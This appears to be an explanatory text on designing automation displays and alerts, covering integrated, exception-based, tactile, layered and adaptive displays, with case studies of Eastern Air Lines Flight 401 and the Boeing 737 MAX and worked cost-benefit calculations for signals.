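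How much a figure hides depends on how the designer combines the readings. Suppose a machine has ten readings, and its display shows only their average deviation from the predicted values. If one reading is 30% off and the other nine are perfect, the average is 3%, which looks like noise. Showing the largest deviation instead would give 30%. The operator would notice that, but wouldn't know which reading was wrong or in which direction. On a jet engine, a hot start (too hot) and a hung start (too slow) could produce the same 30%.

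Integrated displays therefore tend to fail when the operator has noticed a problem and needs to diagnose it. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the component values visible, like the inflow and outflow bars on the DURESS display, but this takes up more of the screen and requires more attention. A health score with no visible components requires the least attention, but gives the operator almost no information for diagnosing the problem when the score drops.

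### Showing only what is abnormal

Display by exception hides a reading while it is normal and shows it when it leaves a set range. Some airliners apply this idea to whole panels. In a "dark cockpit," the lights on the system panels stay off while every system is normal, so a single lit lamp stands out. In the hypothetical control room with 100 subsystems, checking every indicator took 50 seconds of each minute, but with a dark panel the operator could check them all at a glance.

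Pilots using display by exception detected all 96 faults in Summers's trials, but every fault was in the engines. The trials did not include faults in the monitoring software or a slow drift that became dangerous soon after it crossed the threshold.

Suppose a bearing's temperature drifts from its predicted value by half a percentage point a minute. The display shows the reading only once it is 10% off, and the bearing fails at 12%. The reading appears after 20 minutes, which leaves the operator four minutes to act. An operator who could see the reading all along and noticed the drift at 4% would have 16 minutes. The designer could instead show a reading when its current rate of change would take it to the failure point within 15 minutes. The bearing's reading would then appear at 4.5%. But noise can briefly look like a fast trend, so some harmless readings would appear as well.

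Any threshold also affects how people treat the display. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* discusses the trade-off in terms of reliance (carrying on with other work while an alerting system is silent) and compliance (responding to its alerts). A low threshold lets people rely on the system's silence, but the extra false alerts make them comply less. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts, well over half of the alerts may be false. A dark cockpit depends on reliance, so its designer has to choose low thresholds and accept that some lights will come on when nothing is wrong.

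The more serious weakness is that a dead monitor also leaves the panel dark. Suppose the monitoring software catches 99% of faults when it works but is out of action 1% of the time. The share of faults that stay hidden is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 2%,

twice as many as with software that always works. This average understates the danger, because a monitor that fails usually stays failed until somebody finds out, and it hides every fault in the meantime. The takeoff warnings at Detroit and Dallas failed in this way. Their silence could mean that the aircraft was ready or that the warning wasn't working, and the crews had no sign of which.

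A button that lights every lamp on the panel tests only the lamps. A more useful test sends a simulated fault through the sensors' wiring and the software to the panel. Between tests, a separate device can check that the monitor is running and turn on a light if the monitor stops. That device can fail too, but a fault would stay hidden only if both had failed.

### Using touch and the edge of vision

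Much of the feedback from cockpit automation consists of words and numbers that pilots have to look at directly. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter proposed moving some of it to touch and peripheral vision. This draws on multiple-resource theory, which holds that people have partly separate attention for each sense, so a tap on the wrist interferes less with a visual task than another light would. Peripheral vision is poor at detail but good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. Psychologists still debate whether the senses draw on separate attention or whether the benefit comes from not having to move the eyes, though the answer may not matter much to a designer.

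Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) summarizes an experiment that Aaron Sklar and Sarter published in 1999. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode without a command from the pilot. A third had only visual indications of the changes, a third had only a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. Pilots with only visual indications noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The vibration also helped pilots notice changes faster, usually by about a second and in one case by about three.

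Sarter reported that the advantage was greatest under high workload, when the pilots were also managing the automation. The vibrations did not affect how well they held the flight path or noticed other events, such as traffic.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested displays for peripheral vision with a similar task. One group had a more prominent version of the mode annunciator, and another had a strip along the bottom of both monitors. According to Sarter, both displays improved detection significantly without harming the other tasks, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes under high workload. A follow-up study found that people detect such cues less well against a moving background with objects of a similar color, which is common on modern cockpit displays and partly explains the missed changes.

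Pilots could also tell two kinds of mode change apart by the color of a cue at the edge of their vision or by whether they felt vibration on the inner or outer wrist. They misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 (4%) with vibration.

Even the visual group's 83% is far better than the result of the 2007 experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots noticed a wrong mode once in 60 chances. But the tasks were very different, because detecting mode changes was part of the assignment in the vibration experiment, while pilots in the 2007 experiment had to realize for themselves that a mode did not fit the situation.

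Operators can miss a touch signal because of what they are doing. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while the arm with the device was busy, for example with the aircraft's controls, and researchers at Ohio State University noted that vibrations in a real cockpit might mask the signal. Touch can also convey only a few distinct signals. Gilliland and Schlegel tapped people on the head to indicate threats around an aircraft. People detected every tap, but they located it correctly 93% of the time with six possible locations and only 47% with 12, and they did worse at their other work while doing the task.

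Designers have also tried to convey a direction or a quantity through these channels. In one test of a system that keeps aircraft within their limits, directional vibrations did not improve performance at first, but people learned the task faster. In *Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach*, Caron, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) studied a display for pilots who otherwise have to look back and forth between the view outside and the airspeed indicator. Airspeed suits peripheral vision better than a mode name does, because a pilot can notice it rising or falling without reading.

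### Telling operators what an interruption is about

A strong signal draws an operator's attention before the operator knows whether it is important. Ho, Nikolic and colleagues (2004), in *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management*, described how operators may then dismiss something important or drop their work for something that could have waited. A signal that also conveys a little about its cause could prevent both errors.

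Graded alarms, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, are a simple way to keep operators informed without taking much of their attention. According to Sarter, operators under high workload use these more effectively than alarms that are only on or off. The detector from the earlier false-alarm example shows why, since using both of its thresholds at once gives two kinds of alert.

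| Alert | True | False | Share that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Probable" (above the higher threshold) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| "Possible" (between the two thresholds) | 9 | 899 | 1% |

An operator could respond to a "probable" signal at once and leave a "possible" one for the next pause in the work. The detector is no better than before, but it now gives different signals for very different chances of a hazard.

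Ho, Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management*, tested a more detailed interruption notice with 32 students who ran a simulated air traffic control sector. A flashing red box signaled that they had another task waiting, in which they had to count fast pulses of light, sound or vibration. One group automatically saw which sense the task would use, how urgent it was and how much time remained. The other group saw only the box and had to click for these details.

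Participants used the information sensibly. Visual tasks produced more errors when combined with the traffic task, and participants did only 16% of them while still controlling traffic, compared with 37% of the sound and vibration tasks. When a task could wait, they put off visual ones for 22 seconds on average, compared with about 15 for sound and 16 for vibration. Ho and colleagues also concluded that people who had not received the details did worse on urgent tasks than on those that could wait. The averages printed in the paper show the opposite, so that conclusion needs to be tested again.

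In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009) used cues that described a waiting task as well as announcing it. Thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen while supervising a simulated spacecraft's water system. A flashing circle or a vibration on one finger announced each water task. The cue's location indicated the subsystem, its pulse rate the task's importance, and its length how long the task would take. For comparison, a small exclamation mark showed only that a task was waiting.

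Participants detected 99% of both the flashing circles and the vibrations, and 83% of the exclamation marks. They followed instructions to switch to important tasks in 93% of cases and switched to unimportant ones in only 1%, counting cues whose importance they had read correctly. But they read the whole message correctly only 71% of the time. They got the subsystem right in 95% of cases, the importance in 88% and the duration in 83%. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all three right would be

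0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831 = 70%,

almost exactly what happened. Each extra item in a cue brings its own errors, and participants didn't use the duration when deciding whether to switch, so that item added errors for little benefit.

The flashing circles also slightly reduced accuracy on the sums, from 97.4% to 93.8%, whereas vibrations made little difference. Detection would probably be lower in practice, because the students kept their fingers still and received a cue in half of the trials. An operator who gets one vibration a month may have forgotten what the pulse rate means.

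The timing of an interruption also matters. Sarter cited a comparison by Daniel McFarlane in which people responded promptly to immediate interruptions but made more errors in the work they were doing. When they could choose when to be interrupted, they did their continuous work more accurately but sometimes risked dealing with the interruption too late. A designer can compromise by holding a signal until the operator pauses or a maximum delay has passed. This is reasonable for a signal about a slowly draining battery, but a signal that an autopilot is at its limit should be immediate.

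### A summary with detail on request

A layered display keeps a summary in view and lets the operator open the detail in one step. Suppose the designer of the 20-subsystem control room sorts the subsystems into five groups with one light each. Each once-a-minute check then takes 2.5 seconds instead of ten, and the operator opens a group only when its light changes.

This works if something prompts the operator to look further. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants who had to click for details made 61% of their requests within two seconds of noticing the red box, even though clicking briefly took them away from the traffic. They knew a task was waiting and that the details would help them plan. An operator who suspects nothing has no such reason to click. On the Royal Majesty, a summary light that showed only whether each device was running would not have prompted the second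 officer to check the GPS position, because the receiver was still running.

The summary should include any condition that operators would not think to ask about, such as a controller that has switched to a backup source of data. Designers can also mark groups whose details have changed since the operator last opened them, but too many marks would bring back the clutter that layering was meant to remove.

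*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that works roughly this way. In the study, 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to direct nine robots that moved six objects to a goal within eight minutes. Each tablet showed the robots through its camera, and the researchers compared four versions of the display.

- No transparency gave no feedback beyond the camera view.
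- Central transparency put each robot's status and direction beside it, so participants saw them only when they pointed the tablet at that robot.
- Peripheral transparency put icons for all the robots and objects at the edges of the screen, with a log of the other operator's last three actions.
- Mixed transparency combined the central and peripheral versions, so it had an overview at the edge and detail where the participant pointed the tablet.

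"Peripheral" here means the edge of the screen. Participants still had to look directly at the icons and text, unlike in Nikolic and Sarter's use of peripheral vision.

Participants preferred the mixed version. They rated it best for the amount and quality of information and for understanding what their teammate was doing, and said it took the least effort. However, they rated the robots' status clearest with the central version and reported the most trust with the peripheral one. Scores did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.14), though teams improved over their four games, which could have hidden a modest difference. Patel and colleagues concluded that people prefer central to peripheral transparency, but a split of ten people to eight is weak support for this. The study provides stronger evidence that people like having both layers than that having both improves their performance.

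### Adjusting the display to the operator

Layering relies on operators to ask for more information, whereas an adaptive display tries to estimate when they need it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built an adaptive display that estimates a person's trust and workload and uses those estimates to control how much information they see.

In the simulated mission, a person searches 15 buildings, half of which contain gunmen on average. A robot surveys each building first and recommends light or heavy armor. It is right 70% of the time. Searching takes three seconds in light armor and seven in heavy armor, but a person in light armor who meets gunmen loses another 20 seconds. With low transparency, the person sees the robot's finding and its recommendation. Medium transparency adds a bar showing the level of danger the robot's sensor measured, and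 high transparency also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.

The costs show what the extra information is worth. When the robot recommends light armor, following it takes on average

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds.

Heavy armor always takes seven seconds per building, so a person who sees only the recommendation should wear it everywhere. If the thermal images let the person choose correctly every time, the average would fall to five seconds, but studying seven images could easily take up the two seconds saved.

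The adaptive display repeats four steps.

1. It holds an estimate of how likely it is that the person's trust is high, and another for workload.
2. It uses these estimates, the robot's recommendation and whether the previous recommendation was right to choose a level of transparency.
3. It records whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to answer.
4. It updates both estimates and moves on to the next building.

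Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the program can't measure trust or workload and has to infer them from behavior. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people recruited online. It starts with an 87% chance that trust is high. A person with high trust rejects a recommendation 2.13% of the time, and a person with low trust 99.7% of the time. After a single rejection at the start, the chance that trust is high falls to

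(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) = 13%.

"Trust" in this model is therefore little more than whether the person agreed last time. But someone may reject a recommendation because the thermal images clearly showed it was wrong, without trusting the robot any less in general. The model also treats slow answers as a sign of high workload, but a person may be slow because they are reading the images carefully.

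The program chooses the level by weighing wrong decisions against slow ones. With equal weights, it never showed the thermal images. With wrong decisions weighted about ten or 19 times as heavily as slow ones, it showed the images when trust was very likely to be high, to discourage people from following the robot too readily.

Akash and colleagues then tested the three weightings on 197 other people. Displays that always showed the images led to the best decisions but the slowest answers. The adaptive displays fell between constant high and constant low transparency in both decision quality and speed. The version with about ten times the weight on decisions led to better choices than constant medium transparency, but slower answers. Designers can therefore use the weights to balance accuracy against speed. But showing the images in randomly chosen buildings might also give a result between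 the extremes. Comparing the adaptive display with a random one that showed the images equally often would show whether estimating trust and workload helped.

An adaptive display also gives the operator another changing state to keep track of. Akash and colleagues acknowledged that their program sometimes changed the transparency rapidly from one building to the next. They had fitted the model to missions in which transparency stayed the same, so it leaves out any effect of the changes themselves. Missing thermal images are obvious, but a missing reading in a control room could mean that the value is normal, that the monitor has failed, or that the display has hidden the reading because the operator seemed busy. This resembles an indirect mode change on the 747-400, because the operator unintentionally changes the display by answering slowly.

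Hiding information from a busy person can also keep their workload high. In the fitted model, people with high workload were more likely to remain in that state with low transparency than with medium. Akash and colleagues thought that low transparency might give people too little information to decide, so that deciding took more time and effort. An operator in an emergency may be slow for the same reason.

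One remedy is for the program to propose a change and let the operator make it. In an experiment on switching between automatic and manual control, people made a smaller proportion of mode errors when they were signaled to make the switch themselves than when the system made it and notified them. Proposals should be rare, though, because they also take attention, and having to choose the transparency level raised workload ratings in one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments.

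### Matching techniques to states

These techniques work best together, because one can make up for another's weakness. For example, a vibration can prompt an operator to look at an integrated figure, with the separate readings one click away.

| Technique | Kind of state it suits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integration | Several values with a known relationship | Water entering and leaving a tank |
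| Display by exception | A state that is nearly always normal and leaves time to act after it crosses a limit | Oil quantity in cruise |
| Touch or the edge of vision | A sudden change that the operator must notice within seconds | An uncommanded mode change |
| Layering | Detail that explains something the summary already shows | Which sensor a controller has stopped using |
| Adaptive display | Supporting detail that the operator can safely do without for a while | The reasons behind a recommendation |

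## Which automation states are most worth making salient?

A vibration on the wrist gets a pilot's attention partly because nothing else vibrates there. If designers used it for every pump that switched on, pilots would soon stop noticing it. Designers therefore have to decide which states deserve a strong signal and which can stay on a panel for operators to check.

### More authority calls for more feedback

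*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (2026), a summary of Parasuraman and Riley's paper, attributes to them the claim that the more authority automation has, the more feedback its operators need. Authority here means what the automation can do without anyone's agreement, such as how far it can move a control and how often.

More powerful automation can do more damage before someone stops it. Lee and Seppelt write in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that people's role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful, though designers often expect the opposite. The FAA's design standard calls automation with poor feedback "silent" and warns that its behavior may surprise users.

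Designers can also apply the principle in reverse by reducing the automation's authority. In an experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target and monitored their systems by hand while a computer handled the targeting. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, where they made the final decision to release the weapon, than under full automation, where the computer released it. This suggests that people who keep a decision for themselves stay more alert to the rest of the work, though it doesn't show that the pilots would have caught a targeting error.

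Designers can't decide which states to signal from the automation's authority alone. An autopilot in cruise has almost complete control of the aircraft's path, but it constantly makes small corrections, and signaling each one would be useless.

### Five criteria

A signal prevents harm only if the change could do harm, the operator would otherwise have missed it, and something can still be done about it. Every signal also takes attention, including those that turn out not to matter. A designer can therefore ask five questions about a state.

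- How much authority does the automation have? This limits how far it can push the process on its own.
- How bad would it be to miss the change? An autopilot that stops holding altitude is a nuisance at 35,000 feet and can be fatal at 2,000.
- How likely is the operator to miss it without a signal?
- Can the operator still do something useful? This depends on the time left and on having a control that works.
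- How often would the signal appear?

A function's authority overlaps with the harm that could follow if an operator missed a change in it, so a designer should not count the same danger twice. Both are still worth assessing, because engineers know a function's authority when they design it, but the harm depends on circumstances they may not foresee. If nobody can predict the harm, authority is a reasonable substitute.

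The table applies the questions to five common kinds of state. The answers are judgments, and a particular system could reverse any of them.

| State | Would the operator miss it? | Time to act | How often | Suitable signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncommanded mode change | Probably, if the process looks the same at first | Seconds to minutes | Occasionally | Interrupt the operator |
| Silent degradation, such as a lost data source | Very probably, because the output still looks normal | Often hours | Rarely | Interrupt once, then keep a mark in view until someone fixes it |
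| Nearness to a limit | Probably, while the automation compensates | Shrinks as the limit approaches | Rarely | Show the margin all the time, and interrupt while there is time to take over smoothly |
| Disengagement | Only if the operator did not intend it | Often seconds | Often on purpose, rarely by accident | Confirm an intended one briefly, and make an accidental one hard to ignore |
| Routine switching | Often, but it seldom matters | Usually plenty | Constantly | Show it on a panel, and signal only a failure to switch |

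A display needs to show silent degradation for as long as it lasts. The Royal Majesty's receiver chirped for only one second to signal a condition that lasted more than 30 hours. A display must also show that the automation is nearing a limit before the automation disengages, because an operator who takes over at the limit also has to handle whatever the automation was counteracting. On China Airlines Flight 006, the aircraft rolled onto its back after the captain disconnected the autopilot.

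Whether the operator commanded a change is only a rough guide to its importance. The FAA's standard also recommends telling users when they have selected a potentially unsafe mode themselves.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose gear failed to come on. The gear was down, but both bulbs in the light had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The two worked on the light's jammed lens while the second officer went below the cockpit floor to look for the gear. About six minutes after the captain's order, the aircraft flew into the swamp. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two died later from their injuries.

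The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) concluded that the autopilot spent the last 288 seconds of the flight in a mode called control wheel steering. In this mode, it holds the nose at a steady angle, which the pilot can change with light pressure on the control wheel. The captain may have switched off altitude hold by accidentally pushing on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds was enough, depending on which autopilot was on. When altitude hold switched off, the lever that engaged the autopilot stayed where it was, but a light below the windshield went out and "ALT" disappeared from both pilots' panels.

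| Event | Time before impact |
| --- | --- |
| The altitude hold apparently switches off | 288 seconds |
| Thrust starts to fall | 160 seconds |
| A half-second chord sounds, 250 feet below the selected altitude | 94 seconds |
| The air traffic controller, whose radar has shown 900 feet, asks how things are going | 32 seconds |
| The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" | 7 seconds |
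| The radio altimeter starts to beep | 2 seconds |

This mode change meets all the criteria for a strong signal. The autopilot had authority over the aircraft's pitch, an unnoticed descent from 2,000 feet would be fatal, and there was little to see outside on a moonless night over unlit swamp. A signal when the mode changed would have given the crew about three times as long to respond as the chord did. At first, they would only have needed to switch the altitude hold back on.

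The existing indications were weak because they consisted of lights going out. The first officer had a chance to notice this about half a minute after the change, when he selected a new heading on the autopilot's controls. Someone also pulled the nose up slightly then, which stopped an initial loss of 100 feet, but the crew apparently didn't notice the new mode that had caused it.

Knowing the mode would also have changed what the pilots did next. The NTSB believed one or both of them deliberately reduced thrust because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. This would have slowed the aircraft if altitude hold had been on, but in control wheel steering it helped start the descent.

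The L-1011 had an amber light that flashed when the aircraft left its selected altitude, but Eastern had disabled it below 2,500 feet. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a review of lessons from the accident, suggests that the airline may have wanted to avoid nuisance alerts, for example during visual approaches. That would be a reasonable use of the last criterion, but the rule also disabled the light for an aircraft that was supposed to stay at 2,000 feet. A rule that disabled the light only when the gear was down would have had the same result, because the landing gear lever was down.

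The NTSB recommended making the flashing light work at low altitude. The FAA went further and concluded that an accidental change of autopilot mode should be made "compelling and unmistakable," but acknowledged that nobody knows whether the light would have been enough. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators already showed the descent. The captain had not made sure that anyone was watching them, and a display could not have divided the work among the crew.

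The wording of a signal would have mattered too. Eastern did not allow its pilots to use control wheel steering in service, so they had little experience with it and did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude. A message that the altitude hold was off would probably have meant more to them than the name of the mode that had replaced it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A better display would have solved less of the problem with MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down before the two 737 MAX crashes. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing met the air. If pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

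On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The automation pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered each movement until the last few. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major," two steps below "catastrophic." It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem from the moving trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path, and then follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. None of these signs was unique to MCAS, so a pilot who noticed them still had to work out the cause.

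MCAS warranted its own indicator under the five criteria. It had a great deal of authority, an uncorrected activation could be catastrophic, and pilots had only seconds between one movement and the next. An indicator would also have demanded very little of pilots' attention. The FAA (2022) explained that MCAS was meant for conditions in which the aircraft does not normally fly, so the indicator would almost never have come on during an ordinary flight, and pilots would have needed to know about any activation that did occur.

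A good indication would have shown that MCAS was moving the stabilizer and that the two sensors disagreed. The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The indication might have helped the crews connect these alerts with a single cause. But an MCAS message would also have been one more alert for a busy crew, and it would have meant little to pilots who had never heard of MCAS.

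On two of the flights, much depended on what happened after the crew noticed the problem. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, a different crew saw that the aircraft was trimming itself, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the trim was back on about half a minute before impact, and the stabilizer then moved nose-down again. A clearer indication might have led the crew to the switches sooner, but it could not have reduced the force needed to move the controls.

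A display also could not have corrected the failures that came before the Lion Air flight. Malaysiakini reported that Indonesian investigators found a repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, and that there were strong indications the airline's staff did not test it during installation. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also lists a lack of proper pilot training. Molloy (2019) writes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators' final report listed nine contributing factors.

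Boeing's corrections mainly reduced the function's authority. According to the FAA, MCAS can now act only once each time the angle is too high, it ignores a sensor that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilots are unable to control the aircraft with the column. The sensors on both accident flights differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the 5.5-degree limit would have kept MCAS from acting on the false readings. Boeing also activated the sensor-disagreement warning on every aircraft. This order of priorities seems right, because limiting a function that can overpower its operators is more urgent than improving its display.

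### A value calculation

The criteria can be combined into a rough estimate of what a signal is worth:

benefit = harmful events × gain in detection × chance of useful action × loss avoided,

cost = signals × cost per signal.

The gain in detection is the extra share of harmful events that operators would notice because of the signal. All the figures in the table are invented and cover 1,000 hours of operation. The losses and costs are in minutes of an operator's attention, so each signal takes 12 seconds.

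| | Mode change | Routine pump switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful events | 2 | 1 |
| Gain in detection | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of useful action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss avoided per event | 1,000 | 50 |
| Benefit | 720 | 18 |
| Signals | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cost per signal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total cost | 100 | 400 |
| Net value | 620 | −382 |

The mode change is worth signaling and the pump switch is not. The pump signal would break even only if missing a harmful switch cost

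400 / (1 × 0.4 × 0.9) = about 1,111,

which is 22 times the assumed loss.

A signal's benefit is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. The radio altimeter on Flight 401 gave a clear warning of a fatal event, but with two seconds left the crew had almost no chance to act usefully on it.

The calculation can also show how to improve a signal. Only 2 of the 500 mode changes are harmful, so operators who hear a tone for all of them will probably learn to ignore it. Suppose 50 of the changes are uncommanded, including both harmful ones. If only those 50 trigger the tone, one tone in 25 marks a harmful change, up from one in 250. The cost falls from 100 to 10, and the net value rises to 710.

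### Which inputs are hard to estimate?

Designers can usually count signals by running the software on recorded operations. The other inputs are less certain, especially for the most dangerous events. Suppose a mode change causes harm once in a million hours instead of twice in a thousand. With the other figures unchanged, the signal breaks even at a loss of about 280,000 minutes. An air crash is a far greater loss by any reasonable measure, but the estimated benefit is now a tiny rate multiplied by an enormous loss. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the benefit could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Boeing's assessment of MCAS shows that experienced engineers can also misjudge whether pilots will take useful action.

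Estimates of the gain in detection usually come from experiments in which people expect faults, and the gain may be smaller in ordinary work. This matters little in the invented example, because the mode signal breaks even at a gain of about 0.06, far below the estimate. A designer who finds such a wide margin can stop refining the estimate and work on signals that are closer to breaking even.

The cost per signal is difficult for a different reason. It depends on all the other signals. Suppose the pump and the mode change use the same tone, and the 2,000 pump signals make operators half as likely to benefit from the mode signal. The gain in detection for mode changes falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and their benefit from 720 to 360. The pump signal's true net value is then

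18 − 400 − 360 = −742.

Designers who assess each signal separately will miss this loss and approve too many signals. They should compare whole sets of signals, which takes more work but better reflects what an operator has to monitor.

A single total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Calculating it requires a common unit, but that doesn't justify putting an operator's lost minutes and a passenger's death on the same scale. Where deaths are possible, a designer might reasonably set a minimum chance of detection first, then use the calculation only to choose among designs that meet it.

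### Choosing the smallest sufficient display

A more formal method avoids estimating losses. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) treats choosing what to display as a sensor selection problem. Engineers use sensor selection to find the fewest measurements that reveal what a system is doing. Here, each measurement is something the display could show, and the aim is to find the smallest set from which the user can work out everything the task requires.

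The method needs a mathematical model of the system:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

The list *x* contains the system's state, *u* contains the control commands, and *y* is what the display shows. *A* and *B* describe how the state changes, and the designer chooses the rows of *C*, one for each display element.

In one example, a robot moves along a line, must stay above a minimum speed, and carries a camera that turns independently. Its state consists of position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. The model assumes that users can work out how fast a displayed value is changing, so someone who sees the position can infer the velocity and acceleration.

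| Displayed | What the user can work out | Number of quantities | Number if velocity is added | Enough for the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Position, velocity, acceleration | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity | Velocity, acceleration | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and camera heading | Both | 2 | 3 | No |

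If adding velocity to the display lets the user work out more quantities, the display was not sufficient without it. Either position or velocity alone is enough, but acceleration and heading together are not, so a display with more elements can be less useful.

Vinod and colleagues also require the display to reveal more to users who trust the automation less. Position is still enough for a user who should be able to work out three quantities, but the smallest display that lets a user work out all four shows position and camera heading.

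A designer can check all 15 possible displays of four elements by hand, but 20 elements allow more than a million, so much of the paper concerns faster ways to search. Vinod and colleagues applied these methods to a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points.

The method is useful for finding information that a display lacks, but it has two serious limitations. It assumes that the automation works correctly, although the states most worth signaling are often those in which it doesn't. It also assumes that users perceive and understand whatever the display shows. By this standard, a single altimeter would have been enough to keep the crew of Flight 401 informed of their altitude and rate of descent, but they had two and still didn't notice the descent in time.

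A designer could relax the first assumption by requiring a display that still works if any one element is lost. For the robot, that means showing both position and velocity, since either is enough alone. The operator can also check them against each other, because if the velocity doesn't match the change in position, one of them must be wrong.

Modes need a different kind of model because they change in discrete steps. Vinod and colleagues cite earlier methods for finding mode confusion and minimal displays in such systems. The basic test is similar. If a display looks the same in two situations where the automation will behave differently, the user can't predict what will happen and the display needs another element. The altimeter and airspeed indicator of a 747-400 in VNAV ALT mode fail this test before a planned descent.

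These methods determine what should be available to the operator. The five criteria are still necessary to decide which of it should interrupt.

### Testing the choice

When Boeing tested MCAS in a simulator, it made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this, according to the NTSB. The test pilots therefore dealt with the stabilizer without the stick shaker and other alerts, so the tests did not show how pilots would respond to all of them at once. Aerospace America reported that the tests the NTSB recommended would consider how all possible alerts affect pilots' ability to recognize and respond to a failure. The FAA's design standard already required testing each new automated component with the complete system, in normal and failure modes, and with representative users in a realistic setting.

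A test of a new signal could follow these steps.

1. Recruit people who do the job, and randomly assign them to work with or without the signal. The later evaluations of the MAX included crews from airlines as well as Boeing's own pilots.
2. Let the automation work normally for a long time, and don't tell participants that the study concerns failures.
3. Give them realistic competing work, including a distraction as absorbing as a jammed light.
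4. Introduce one unannounced failure, with every other alert that the same cause would set off.
5. Run other sessions in which nothing fails, to count unnecessary reactions, and some in which the signal itself is wrong.

Each participant can be truly surprised only once, because anyone who has met a failure will be looking for the next, so these tests need many participants. Suppose half of the participants notice the failure without the signal. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 90%, researchers need about 20 people in each group. Detecting an improvement to 60% would take nearly 400 in each.

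The researchers should score detection, diagnosis, response and workload separately. These are invented results for a signal that marks an uncommanded mode change.

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed that something had changed | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correctly said what had changed | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Took the right action in time | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
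| Average workload rating | 45 | 46 |
| Radio calls missed in the next minute | 2 | 9 |

The gain in detection is 0.4, the same as in the value calculation. But the share of people who took the right action in time rose by only 0.05. Using this measured figure in place of 0.4 × 0.9, the benefit is

2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 100,

down from 720. Signaling the 50 uncommanded changes costs 10, so the signal is still worth having, but its net value falls from 710 to 90. The workload ratings are almost identical, but the missed radio calls show that people neglected other work while they tried to understand the signal. Making it louder would not help, since most people already notice it. The designer should change the message so that it states what the automation has stopped doing, then repeat the test with new participants.
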